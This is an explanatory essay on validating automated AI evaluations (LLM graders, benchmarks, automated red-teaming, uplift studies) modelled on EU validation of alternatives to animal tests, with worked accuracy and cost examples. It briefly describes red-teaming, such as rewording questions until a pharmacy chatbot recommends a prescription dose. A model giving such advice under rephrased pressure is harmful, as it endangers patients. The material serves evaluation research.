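# Validating automated AI evaluations before they replace human testing, on the model of EU validation of alternatives to animal tests

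## What EU validation is, and which human tests AI evaluation is replacing

Validation is the process of showing that a test is reliable and relevant for a stated purpose. In the European Union, a new laboratory method normally has to go through validation before regulators accept it in place of an animal test. For example, companies once had to test whether a chemical irritates skin by putting it on the shaved backs of rabbits, but they can now often use a small sheet of human skin cells grown in a dish. Before regulators agreed to the change, scientists had to show that the skin-cell test gives the same result on different days and in different laboratories, and that the result has some bearing on what the chemical does to people.

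AI developers are also replacing human tests with automated ones. People test AI systems by reading and rating the output, by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and by taking part in experiments on what a system helps them to do. Software now does a growing part of each of these jobs, usually after much lighter checks than a cell test undergoes. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, judged current AI evaluation insufficient and looked for lessons in transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering. EU validation may also offer lessons, because it deals specifically with replacing one test with another. However, the argument for applying it to AI draws on two separate literatures, and doing so is not an established practice in either. Toxicologists wrote their rules for chemicals, so applying each rule to a language model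 requires a separate inference, and some of those inferences fail.

### Replacing animal tests in the EU

In 1959, W.M.S. Russell and R.L. Burch set out three aims for animal experimentation: reduce the number of animals, refine procedures to cause less suffering, and replace conscious animals with non-sentient material. Toxicologists now call these the 3Rs. A 1986 European directive gave them legal backing. *Alternative methods in toxicology* (Kandárová and Letašiová, 2011) recounts that Article 7 of the directive prohibited an animal experiment if another "scientifically satisfactory" method was reasonably and practicably available. Under Article 23, the European Commission and the member states were to encourage research into such methods and their validation.

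The directive did not specify how to determine whether a method was satisfactory. In 1991 the Commission set up the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM) to evaluate new methods and keep a database of them. The successor law, the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), made ECVAM the formal reference laboratory. It is now called EURL ECVAM, the EU Reference Laboratory for alternatives to animal testing. It is part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and is based at the Centre's site in Ispra, Italy.

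The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes the test guidelines that its member countries share, defines validation as establishing the reliability and relevance of a method for a defined purpose. *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology* (Patterson, Whelan and Worth, 2021) starts from this definition.

Reliability means that a test gives the same result over time, within and between laboratories, when everyone follows the same protocol. Relevance means that the result is linked to the effect in the species that matters, usually humans, and is useful for the test's purpose. A test can be reliable without being relevant. *Validation and quality control of replacement alternatives* (Leist, Hasiwa and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of body weight, which scales measure well but which hardly responds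 to acute poisoning, whereas blood pressure or vomiting may.

The definition of validation includes the method's purpose because the purpose affects what the evidence has to cover. A method intended for an OECD guideline must work for a wide range of chemicals and predict standard kinds of harm, while one used to support the safety of a single biological therapy can be highly specialised. A claim that a test is "validated" is therefore incomplete unless it names the purpose.

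In 2004 Thomas Hartung, then head of ECVAM, and his colleagues divided validation into seven modules, which the skin-cell test can illustrate.

- Test definition: the developer writes down what the test measures, why the measurement should reflect the biological effect, and the prediction model, which is the rule that turns a raw result into a prediction (for instance, "if no more than half of the cells survive, call the chemical an irritant").
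- Repeatability within a laboratory: one laboratory tests the same chemicals several times and checks whether its own results agree.
- Transfer: a second operator or laboratory learns the test from the protocol and shows that it can carry the test out.
- Repeatability between laboratories: two to four laboratories run the same protocol on the same chemicals and compare results, usually in a ring trial, where the participants do not know which chemical is which.
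- Predictive capacity: the validators compare the test's predictions with reference results, including results for chemicals that the developer did not use to build the test, and report the errors in each direction (as sensitivity and specificity).
- Applicability domain: the validators state for which classes of chemicals the predictions are reliable.
- Performance standards: the validators set a list of reference chemicals with which the maker of a similar test can later show that it is equivalent to the original.

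The list is still in use. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Submission of new test methods to EURL ECVAM*, a developer first sends a shorter form for a preliminary assessment. If EURL ECVAM invites a complete submission, the developer must fill in a detailed template that follows the 2004 modules. An independent scientific committee reviews the evidence, and legal acceptance then requires a further decision.

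Dividing validation into modules lets validators gather evidence for the separate parts more flexibly, while still requiring all of it. In the older, linear procedure, a developer perfected the protocol, moved it to other laboratories, and then measured the finished test's repeatability and accuracy. *Validation of Toxicogenomics-Based Test Systems*, a report of a meeting on tests that track the activity of many genes at once, objected that this sequence suits a stable test better than one whose technology keeps changing. If every improvement sends the developer back to the start, useful innovations are needlessly delayed. AI developers change both their systems and their evaluation tools far more often than toxicologists change a cell test, so they would need at least as much flexibility as the modular approach provides.

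### How developers evaluate AI systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple example is a few hundred school arithmetic problems with an answer key. The developer runs the AI system on all the problems and reports the percentage correct.

Many AI outputs have no answer key. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether a reply to an angry customer is polite. An automated grader is a program, often another language model, that scores such outputs in place of a human judge. A developer might give it a written description of politeness and have it score ten thousand replies overnight on a scale of one to five.

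Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system fail or cause harm. In human red-teaming, a person does the searching, and might spend an afternoon rewording a question until a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dose it should have left to a doctor. In automated red-teaming, a program generates the attacks. It might write a thousand versions of the pharmacy question, record which ones worked, and produce variations on those.

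An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. For example, researchers could ask two groups of volunteers to complete the same tax return, give only one group a chatbot, and count each group's mistakes. The same design works for harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to state-of-the-art evaluations such as benchmarking, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

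Outside experts do some of this testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving independent organisations early versions of the company's models before release, a practice that began with GPT-4. For GPT-5, the outside assessments covered deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity, among other risks. Some of these assessments used benchmarks, so not all external testing is done by people.

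Automation can replace people at several points in AI evaluation, and each replacement needs different evidence to justify it.

In the simplest case, an automated grader replaces a human judge and assesses the same output. A developer can give 500 customer-service replies to both the grader and a panel of readers, and count how often their judgments match. Toxicologists do something similar when they run a set of chemicals through a cell test and compare the results with the animal data.

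A benchmark that replaces a study with people leaves out more. The volunteers in the tax experiment may phrase their questions badly, misread a correct answer or ignore it, and a score on a set of tax questions reflects none of that. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar gap in programming, where users may misunderstand and misapply AI-written code even when it runs as intended. A benchmark score and a study result each describe a whole system, so they can't be compared output by output. The validator has to check whether systems with higher scores also help people more, which takes results from many systems. Toxicologists can order another fifty chemicals to test, but researchers may not have run the same human study on fifty AI systems.

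Deciding whether an automated attacker can replace a human red team requires comparing the sets of failures they find. Each could find fifty failures, with none in common. A count of successful attacks would make them look interchangeable, and a developer who then dismissed the human team would miss the failures that only the human team finds.

In AI evaluation, there is also often no existing human test to replace. Regulators, by contrast, had required animal tests for decades, and the results were on file. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations, as of December 2023, took account of how people and the system interact. In many cases, then, a benchmark is used where a human study should have been done, and someone has to do that study before the benchmark can be validated against it.

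### Target outcome, reference standard and proxy

The comparison between toxicology and AI rests on three things both fields have: a target outcome, a reference standard and a proxy. The target outcome is what everyone ultimately cares about. In toxicology, this is adverse effects on human health or the environment, which the Joint Research Centre's chapter *Validation of Alternative In Vitro Methods to Animal Testing* (2016) calls the "target system". The proxy is the new test, and the reference standard is the accepted test that validators compare it with.

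| Layer | Skin irritation | Grader for a judge | Benchmark for a study with people | Automated attacker for a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target outcome | A chemical injures someone's skin | Users receive rude or harmful replies | People do useful or harmful things with the system's help | Someone misuses the system after release |
| Reference standard | Test on rabbits | Panel of human judges | Uplift study | Expert red-teamers |
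| Proxy | Test on human skin cells | Language model that scores replies | Set of questions with a scoring rule | Program that generates attacks |

The middle layer is itself a stand-in, as Leist and colleagues explain for toxicology. Ideally, validators would compare a new test with human data, but such data are often missing, so they need some other "gold standard". In many past cases they used results from animal tests, which are themselves models. Any accuracy figure for the new test holds only relative to the chosen standard, a point that Leist and colleagues say people often neglect.

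Suppose a chemical irritates rabbits' skin but not humans'. If a cell test is scored against the rabbit test, it gets credit for calling the chemical an irritant, and a result that correctly predicts the human response is counted as a miss. A perfect score would mean that the cell test had copied the animal test's mistakes. Kandárová and Letašiová expected that developing tests for more complex kinds of harm would force toxicologists to re-examine how well the traditional animal tests agree with effects in humans.

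Expert testing of AI has the same weakness. The judge who reads a transcript is not the user who acted on it. Volunteers in an uplift study are not criminals, and they stop when the study ends. Hired red-teamers have a limited number of paid hours, while members of the public can keep trying for as long as they like. Misinformation, for example, has to be studied at several levels. Weidinger and colleagues point out that researchers can check factual accuracy from the output alone, but need studies with people to learn whether anyone believes a false claim, and have to examine the wider system in which the AI operates to learn how the claim spreads. An automated grader that matched human fact-checkers perfectly would have matched them only on factual accuracy.

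Skin irritation is a fairly definite effect, and regulators have agreed on how to classify it. It is harder to say precisely what an evaluation of generative AI should measure, because developers deliberately build these systems for uses they do not specify in advance. The top row of the table is therefore much easier to fill in for a chemical than for a chatbot, and an argument that works for one use of the chatbot may not carry over to another.

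Toxicologists have separate principles for validating computer models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. These include a defined effect, an unambiguous algorithm and a stated applicability domain, but they do not explicitly cover reproducibility. Patterson and colleagues explain that the modellers took reproducibility for granted in a software tool. A grader built on a language model is also software, but it can give different outputs for the same input. In this respect it is more like a cell test, and the older modules, with their repeated runs and second laboratories, fit it better.

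### Why each field wants to replace its tests

The EU replaces animal tests largely for the sake of the animals. It lists animal welfare among its values, and the final goal of its 2010 directive is to fully replace live animals in scientific procedures as soon as science allows. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) counts more than 15 million animals used in regulatory testing in the EU between 2015 and 2023. Almost 40% of them, or roughly six million, were used to assess the safety of chemicals.

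A successful validation can also make the animal test unlawful. Under Article 13 of the directive, member states must ensure that nobody carries out an animal procedure if EU legislation recognises a non-animal method of obtaining the same result. A mistake in the validation would then be hard to notice, because laboratories would no longer be producing the animal results that might expose it. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence beforehand. The Commission insists in the roadmap that non-animal approaches must protect people and the environment as well as the established methods do.

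The European Commission also argues that non-animal methods can be cheaper and faster and can shorten the time to market, and it expects a growing industry to sell them. The ethical aim of replacing animal tests would remain even if the new tests cost more.

AI developers automate evaluations mainly for reasons of cost, speed and scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, states, "More frequent deployments require scalable evaluations." The accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, explains that OpenAI can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built a growing suite of automated evaluations to keep up. OpenAI continues to run expert-led "deep dives" alongside them.

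Automated evaluation can be expensive. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours, but Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. In a report on safety benchmarks for general-purpose AI, the Joint Research Centre, which houses EURL ECVAM, recommends a tiered strategy that reserves the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some of the models.

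No equivalent of Article 13 requires AI developers to stop testing with people once an automated method exists, and the EU's code of practice still includes human uplift studies among the methods signatories commit to. The pressure to replace human tests comes from release schedules, which also limit the time for validation. ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed a skin irritation test on EpiSkin, a commercial model of human skin, in 2007, and the OECD guideline followed in 2010. A language model put through a procedure that long would be out of date before the procedure ended.

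## Stating what the proxy is for and how accurate it must be

Validation begins with a written definition of the test, including its purpose and prediction model, which the developer does not change until the validation results are in. In its validation guidance, the OECD (2005) also asks for acceptance criteria at the start of the study, stating how much variability and what level of agreement the validators will accept in a valid test.

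### The prediction model

Suppose 43% of the cells survive in a skin-cell test. The chemical counts as an irritant if the cut-off is 50%, but not if it is 40%. The cut-off serves as the prediction model, which converts the survival figure into a prediction about a rabbit or a person. Without that prediction, there is nothing to compare with the reference standard. *The Importance of the Prediction Model in the Validation of Alternative Tests* (Worth and Balls, 2001) argues that developing the prediction model is as important as developing the cell system, and that a test is valid only once both have passed validation.

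The OECD guidance gives a prediction model four parts: the specific purpose of the test, all the results it can produce, the algorithm that converts each result into a prediction, and the accuracy of those predictions. Developers can easily forget to list some results, such as unclear ones. If the protocol doesn't cover unclear results, each laboratory will handle them in its own way.

Worth and Balls did not require the two components to be validated together. Laboratories might first establish that a cell test gives repeatable results, and someone could later show that those results predict harm. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* describes tests for hormone disruption that validators initially checked only for reliability, and expects this practice to become more common. It also says that scientists should settle a test's relevance before organising a ring trial.

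### Freezing the method before seeing the data

Researchers have already done this with a computational method. *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models* (Li, Mirams and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer model of a human heart cell that uses laboratory measurements of a drug's effects to predict its risk of causing torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart rhythm. Experts sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk, and the developers built the model using 12 of them. Before anyone collected the laboratory data on the other 16, the developers had to fix and record the model, the quantity it computes, the cut-offs between risk categories and the target performance. The model then passed the test on those 16 drugs.

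This order of work prevents the developer from tuning the method to the validation data, even by accident. Suppose a grader catches 70% of failures on average, and a developer tries it on 50 known failures. It has about an 8% chance of catching 40 or more, which would look like a sensitivity of 80%. If the developer tries ten equally good versions and reports the best, the chance of reporting at least 80% rises to about 56%. (That assumes the versions make independent errors. Versions of one grader will tend to make the same errors, so the true figure would be lower.)

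The 16 drugs can serve this purpose only once. Li and colleagues point out that their data are now public, so developers of later models may need a new, hidden set. A developer who adjusts a grader after a disappointing validation likewise needs new transcripts to validate it again.

### What the developer has to document

The OECD is revising its 2005 guidance and is expected to finish in 2027, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference programme from the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro. The draft contains readiness criteria, a checklist for deciding whether a method is worth validating. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, put the average cost of a validation study at $300,000 to $500,000, and one failed study of an oestrogen-receptor assay cost more than $4 million.

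The draft criteria ask for the method's intended regulatory use, a detailed protocol with its critical steps, the main sources of variability, and the kinds of items for which the method works. They also ask how the developer manages data, whether results repeat within and between laboratories, and whether an independent party has audited them. For computational methods, Harrill lists further requirements:

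- a description of the algorithm detailed enough for independent evaluation;
- documented inputs and outputs, including the training data;
- the software version and the other software on which it depends;
- access to the model for independent reviewers;
- an assessment of the model's incorrect predictions.

Validators don't have to turn the answers into a score, and they may adapt the templates to their own programme.

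A developer who builds a grader on another company's language model would have trouble satisfying this list. The developer usually can't document the training data or give reviewers a copy of the model, and the supplier may withdraw the version that the validators tested. Downloadable weights solve the access problem, but the developer often still can't document the training data.

### A specification for one grader

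For example, a pharmacy might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot should not recommend doses of prescription medicines, so a pharmacist reads every reply before it goes out. The pharmacy wants a language model to check the replies instead. The table gives a specification that would meet the toxicologists' requirements. Its items and entries are inferred from their rules, not taken from an existing AI standard.

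| Item | What the developer freezes | What can happen if the developer leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated release of a named language model, with its settings | The supplier updates the model, and the same reply gets a different score |
| Prompt | The exact instructions, with the customer's question included | Without the question, "two a day" could refer to vitamins or to a heart drug |
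| Rubric | A scale from 1 (no dosing advice) to 5 (a specific dose of a prescription medicine), with an example of each score | "Take your usual dose" counts as a failure under one reading and not under another |
| Number of runs | Three, using the middle score | A borderline reply passes or fails depending on how someone combines the runs |
| Threshold | A middle score of 3 or more is a failure, and so is a run without a valid score | The developer picks the cut-off that makes the validation results look best |
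| Decision | Hold the reply and have a pharmacist answer the customer | Nobody can work out what a miss or a false alarm costs |

Even with the same model, prompt and threshold, the number of runs and the rule for combining them can greatly change how often a grader flags a reply. Suppose the grader gives a borderline reply a score of 3 or more, enough to flag it, on 60% of runs. If the developer uses a single run, the reply is flagged 60% of the time. If the developer uses the middle score of three runs, it is flagged 65% of the time. The figure is 94% if any one of the three runs is enough to flag the reply, and 22% if all three must agree.

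### Four purposes that need different evidence

Toxicologists define a test's purpose narrowly. EURL ECVAM and Cosmetics Europe, a trade association, validated two tests on reconstructed human cornea for separating chemicals that need a hazard classification for eye damage or irritation from those that do not. The tests were not meant to distinguish serious damage from irritation, and they were to be used as part of a larger testing strategy.

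Many statements of purpose are less exact. The US National Academies' *Issues in Developing a Scientific Confidence Framework for NAMs* (2023) describes the term "fit for purpose" as often vague and recommends "intended purpose and context of use" instead. It also proposes stating the purpose in two parallel parts, one about people and one about the test, each with a population, an exposure, a comparison and an outcome. For example, the first might concern people who swallow a chemical over many years, and the second rodents that drink it for two years. For the pharmacy, the first would concern customers who might take a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice, and the second a set of replies that a grader scores for dosing advice. Writing both down makes it obvious that the grader does not measure whether customers follow the advice.

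Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Claims About AI* that whether a benchmark score is valid evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, they judge that a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, mostly supports the claim that a system can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but largely fails to support a claim about general reasoning. They recommend that, before deployment in critical areas such as healthcare, developers state which claims their evaluations are meant to support.

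The National Academies committee also thought that people would and should reuse toxicity data for purposes beyond the original one, and it asked for ways to evaluate whether a test suits several uses. An AI developer could easily reuse a grader too, since its scores can serve at least four purposes.

A developer may want to rank several chatbots by how much dosing advice they give. A grader that misses 30% of the failures in every chatbot can still rank them correctly. However, it may rank them incorrectly if one chatbot phrases its doses as questions and the grader misses those. The validator should therefore check whether the grader ranks a varied set of chatbots in the same order as the pharmacists do.

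When a developer uses the grader to track one model over time, a constant bias does little harm, but a change in the grader looks like a change in the chatbot. The developer can check for drift in the grader by rescoring the same set of old replies each month. When the chatbot's style changes, pharmacists also need to read some new replies, because the grader may miss failures in the new style.

**Screening cases for human review.** The OECD describes screening tests as quick, usually simple tests for setting priorities. Some can identify active substances but can't establish that a substance is inactive, and this may be acceptable if further tests follow. If pharmacists see only the replies that the grader flags, nobody checks the others, so the grader needs high sensitivity. More false alarms are acceptable because each takes only a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

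The OECD wants validation to "demonstrate unambiguously" that a replacement test performs at least as well as the existing one. If the grader is to replace human review, the validator therefore needs its sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold, on the kind of replies it will grade in use, and the same two figures for the pharmacists. Most developers would have to collect the pharmacists' figures specially.

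### How accurate the proxy has to be

Toxicologists have no general accuracy threshold. Worth and Balls wanted the required accuracy set case by case, allowing for the variability of both the new test and the animal data. Li and colleagues would make the criteria stricter when using the model has more serious consequences. A simple way to quantify those consequences is to calculate the expected loss per case, as researchers do when they evaluate medical tests.

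Let p be the share of replies that are truly faulty. The test misses a faulty reply with probability 1 − Se, where Se is its sensitivity, and each miss costs M. Misses therefore cost p(1 − Se)M per reply on average. The other replies, a share of 1 − p, are harmless, and the test wrongly flags them with probability 1 − Sp, where Sp is its specificity. Each false alarm costs F. Adding c, the cost of running the test, gives

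expected loss = p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)F + c.

F can be substantial. Li and colleagues report that the established tests for drug-induced heart rhythm problems have kept dangerous drugs off the market, but that their many false alarms may have unduly held back drug development.

Suppose that 5% of the chatbot's replies are faulty and that a false alarm costs €20, because a pharmacist has to write an answer that the chatbot had already got right. A pharmacist who reads the replies catches 80% of the faulty ones, clears 95% of the harmless ones and costs €10 per reply. The grader catches 70%, clears 90% and costs €1. (All the figures are invented, and measuring either sensitivity would require a better judge than the pharmacist, such as a panel with plenty of time.)

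| Cost per reply | Pharmacist, M = €1,000 | Grader, M = €1,000 | Pharmacist, M = €10,000 | Grader, M = €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | €10.00 | €15.00 | €100.00 | €150.00 |
| False alarms | €0.95 | €1.90 | €0.95 | €1.90 |
| Testing | €10.00 | €1.00 | €10.00 | €1.00 |
| Total | €20.95 | €17.90 | €110.95 | €152.90 |

The grader is the better choice only if a miss costs less than €1,610, so it is better at €1,000 and worse at €10,000. Apart from misses, it saves €8.05 per reply. This saving offsets a sensitivity up to 16 percentage points below the pharmacist's when a miss costs €1,000, but only up to 1.6 points below when a miss costs €10,000.

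This standard is more lenient than the OECD's. The grader is less accurate than the pharmacist in both respects, so it would fail as a replacement under the 2005 guidance whatever the value of M. It passes under the formula at €1,000 because the formula weighs money saved on testing against harm to customers, and a regulator may refuse to make that trade.

Comparing only the two tests can also leave out a better option, which is to have a pharmacist answer every question. This is equivalent to treating every reply as faulty, so it would cost 0.95 × €20, or €19 per reply, with no misses. At M = €10,000, that is far cheaper than either test, so the chatbot should not answer these questions.

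Combining the tests may not help either. If the grader screens the replies and a pharmacist checks only the flagged ones, a faulty reply reaches the customer whenever one of them misses it. If their errors are independent, together they catch 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the faulty replies. The expected loss at M = €1,000 is then €24.40, worse than using either test alone. A lower threshold could fix this by raising the grader's sensitivity. If sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 60%, the loss would fall to about €17.70. The pharmacy would therefore need to change the threshold and repeat the validation to use the same language model for screening.

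The result also depends on p. If only 0.5% of replies were faulty, the grader would be cheaper even at M = €10,000, costing €17.99 against €21.00. The developer therefore has to estimate p from real use, not from a test set full of deliberately difficult questions. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. The adjusted estimates were about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hate or toxicity requests per 100,000 queries.

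### When nobody can put a price on a miss

A pharmacy can roughly estimate the harm from a wrong dose, but nobody can confidently estimate the harm from a model that helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. A made-up figure for M would make the calculation look more precise than it is. AI benchmarks offer little help. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the distinctions on principled grounds.

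The formula can still be useful without an exact M, because the developer only needs to know whether M is above or below the break-even point. If a developer uses a grader to choose among early versions of a model, and experts will later test the chosen version thoroughly, a mistake mostly wastes some work, so M is small and a weak proxy may be good enough. If the grader is the last check before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, M is far above any break-even point that cheaper testing could produce, so the proxy has to be almost as sensitive as the experts it replaces. Even that may not be enough, because experts who miss 20% of such failures may themselves be an inadequate safeguard.

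For catastrophic failures, however, p is also uncertain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, so the formula can identify the most demanding purposes but can't set a required sensitivity for them. The developer also pays for testing, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. A developer who counts only its own legal bills and lost sales will enter too small an M and conclude that the cheap test is good enough. Someone who represents the people at risk should therefore help set the acceptance criteria before the results come in.

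## Choosing what the proxy is compared with

Once the developer has frozen the test, the validator needs something to compare it with. *Points of reference in the validation process*, the report of a European validation centre workshop on this choice, discusses reference tests, reference substances and reference results. For skin irritation, these are the rabbit test, a list of chemicals, and the rabbit result on file for each chemical. A well-chosen list of chemicals is of little use if the rabbit results come from badly run studies.

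### How toxicologists choose reference chemicals

Experts usually pick reference chemicals to cover a range of toxic strength, chemical structure and physical properties, such as how readily a chemical dissolves in fat. They also consider precedent and whether good data already exist. These aims can conflict, because the chemicals with the widest range of toxic effects may have similar structures. *Exploring Multi-Objective Trade-offs in Reference Compound Selection for Validation Studies* (Ohto, Yoshikai and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts settle such conflicts by judgement and seldom make the trade-off explicit. The researchers used a search algorithm to build alternative lists of the same length as those in several Japanese validation studies. In an illustrative experiment, changing the mix of chemicals changed the evaluation results even though the modelling method stayed the same,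 so a validator's choice of list can affect a test's score.

The quality of the existing results matters as much as the mix. Skin sensitisation, in which contact with a chemical makes someone allergic to it, is a well-documented example. The usual animal test is the local lymph node assay, in which technicians apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. The chemical counts as a sensitiser if the cells multiply at least three times as fast as in untreated mice.

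In 2021 the OECD adopted Guideline 497, which combines non-animal tests to replace the mouse test. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) explains how an expert group decided which mouse results to use as references. The group accepted a study only if the laboratory had included a control group and reported the concentrations it tested. It excluded natural extracts, whose composition varies. A negative result counted only if the laboratory had tested a concentration of at least 50% or had a valid scientific reason for stopping lower, because a lower concentration might have missed an effect. If a chemical had several acceptable results, the group combined them with a rule similar to taking the median.

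These rules clearly classified 168 chemicals, about 86% of those under review. Of these, 135 were sensitisers and 33 were not. A test that labelled every chemical a sensitiser would be correct for about 80% of this list, so the validator has to report performance on positives and negatives separately. With only 33 negatives, a single chemical changes the specificity by three percentage points. The OECD also ran analyses with additional chemicals that were probably negative.

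Validators must also decide how many borderline chemicals to include. *Performance standards and alternative assays*, which draws lessons from skin sensitisation, warns that results for chemicals near the cut-off are more likely to reflect biological variability. Leaving out all borderline chemicals would make the test look better than it will in use, where such chemicals are common. For eye irritation, the *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* sorts past rabbit results by the effect that led to each classification, such as a clouded cornea, so validators can choose chemicals that cause different kinds of damage.

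The organisers send the chemicals to the laboratories under code numbers, because a technician who knows that a chemical is a strong irritant may read an unclear result as positive or repeat a run that came out negative. The equivalent for an AI grader is to remove the model's name from each transcript and shuffle the transcripts.

### How repeatable the animal tests are

The reference results can vary between experiments. In the Draize eye test, which dates from 1944, technicians put a substance in the eyes of one to three rabbits, score the damage and watch for up to 21 days to see whether it heals. Some of the scoring is subjective. *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) uses results extracted from the files that companies had submitted under EU chemicals law. For 491 substances with at least two usable results, it calculates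 how likely a second test was to agree with the first.

| Result of one test | Another test gives the same result | Another test finds no irritation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or irreversible damage | 73% | 10% |
| Reversible irritation | 33% | 59% |
| Mild reversible irritation | 16% | 80% |
| No irritation | 94% | 94% |

A substance that one test classed as a mild irritant was five times as likely to be classed as harmless in another test as to be classed as mild again. The figure for harmless substances is high partly because most of the substances were harmless. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because about a fifth of the eye-test entries in the full data set used the result from a similar substance, so some apparent repeats may not be separate experiments.

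A more controlled analysis also found considerable variability. In *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, Adriaens, Barroso, Eskes and colleagues (2014) resampled results from individual rabbits to see how much differences between the animals could change the outcome. In one database, these differences alone could have moved about 12% of the chemicals in the middle category to "no category", and at least 11% of those in the most severe category to the middle one.

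The rabbit skin test has a similar weakness. *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* (2021) covers 990 substances that laboratories had tested at least twice. Mild and moderate results each had less than a 50% chance of recurring. The test was more repeatable when the researchers merged the categories into two, one for corrosive and moderately irritating substances and one for everything milder.

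For the mouse lymph node test, Hoffmann (2015), in *LLNA variability*, put the false positive rate on repeat testing at 14–20% and the false negative rate at 4–5%. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, an article arguing that software outperforms animal tests, reports that when several OECD animal tests were repeated, their balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 81% on average, but a toxic finding recurred on average only 69% of the time.

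*Application of Defined Approaches to Assess Skin Sensitization Potency of Isothiazolinone Compounds* reports reproducibility of 80% or more for three non-animal tests used under Guideline 497, higher than for the animal results. All these figures measure how consistently a test gives the same result, not how well it predicts effects in people.

### Scoring a proxy against an imperfect reference

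Suppose a reference sorts items into two classes and gets 15% of them wrong. A perfect proxy will disagree with it on exactly those items, so the proxy scores only 85%.

A proxy that gets 10% of the items wrong, with errors independent of the reference's, scores 78%, while a proxy that reproduces every one of the reference's errors scores 100%. The 78% is the sum of the items both get right (0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%) and the items both get wrong (0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%).

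| Proxy | Share of items it gets right | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 85% |
| Errs 10% of the time, independently | 90% | 78% |
| Copies all the reference's errors | 85% | 100% |

The least accurate proxy gets the highest score. An AI developer could easily produce such a proxy by training a grader on ratings from the same judges who will later serve as the reference. If the judges tend to overrate long answers, the grader will learn to do the same, and its agreement with the judges will rise.

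If the validator knows that the errors are independent and that the reference is right with probability r, the proxy's true accuracy can be recovered from the observed agreement A:

true accuracy = (A − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

With A = 78% and r = 85%, this gives 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%. Without the assumption of independence, the proxy's true accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. The proxy and the reference disagree on 22% of the items. At best, the proxy is right on all the items that the reference gets wrong. That accounts for 15 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement, so its error rate is 7%. At worst, the proxy is also wrong on the 15% of items that the reference gets wrong, as well as on the 22% where the two disagree, for an error rate of 37%.

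When the proxy may outperform the reference, as when an automated attacker finds real failures that human red-teamers missed, a better judge needs to recheck the items on which the two disagree. The judge should also recheck a random sample of the items on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can never lower the proxy's score, because it misses the errors that the proxy shares with the reference.

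### Comparing with both animals and people

Guideline 497 uses a second reference that is closer to the target outcome. It covers what the OECD calls "defined approaches", each of which is a fixed combination of tests with a fixed rule for interpreting the results. The simplest, called "2 out of 3", uses three tests that follow the steps by which a skin allergy develops:

- whether the chemical binds to proteins, which the laboratory checks by measuring how much of two synthetic protein fragments it uses up;
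- whether it activates skin cells, for which the laboratory uses human cells engineered to produce light when a particular defence gene switches on;
- whether it activates immune cells, which then carry more of two marker molecules on their surface.

A chemical counts as a sensitiser if at least two of the tests are positive, and as a non-sensitiser if at least two are negative. The OECD also worked out a borderline range around each cut-off. *Accounting for Precision Uncertainty of Toxicity Testing* explains that such ranges are used because limited reproducibility makes a positive or negative verdict unreliable near the cut-off. The approach gives no conclusion when a borderline result leaves no two clear results in agreement.

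A majority rule helps when one test makes an error that the others don't, but not when all three miss the same thing. None of the three measures how the body absorbs or breaks down the chemical, and none measures the multiplication of T cells, which is the later immune response that the mouse test detects.

The expert group scored the combinations against both the mouse data and human patch tests, in which researchers had put chemicals on volunteers' skin. Scoring them against mouse data alone would have counted any improvement on the mouse test as an error. The group also scored the mouse test against the human results, so regulators could judge the existing test by the same standard. The OECD concluded that the combinations separated sensitisers from non-sensitisers at least as well as the mouse test.

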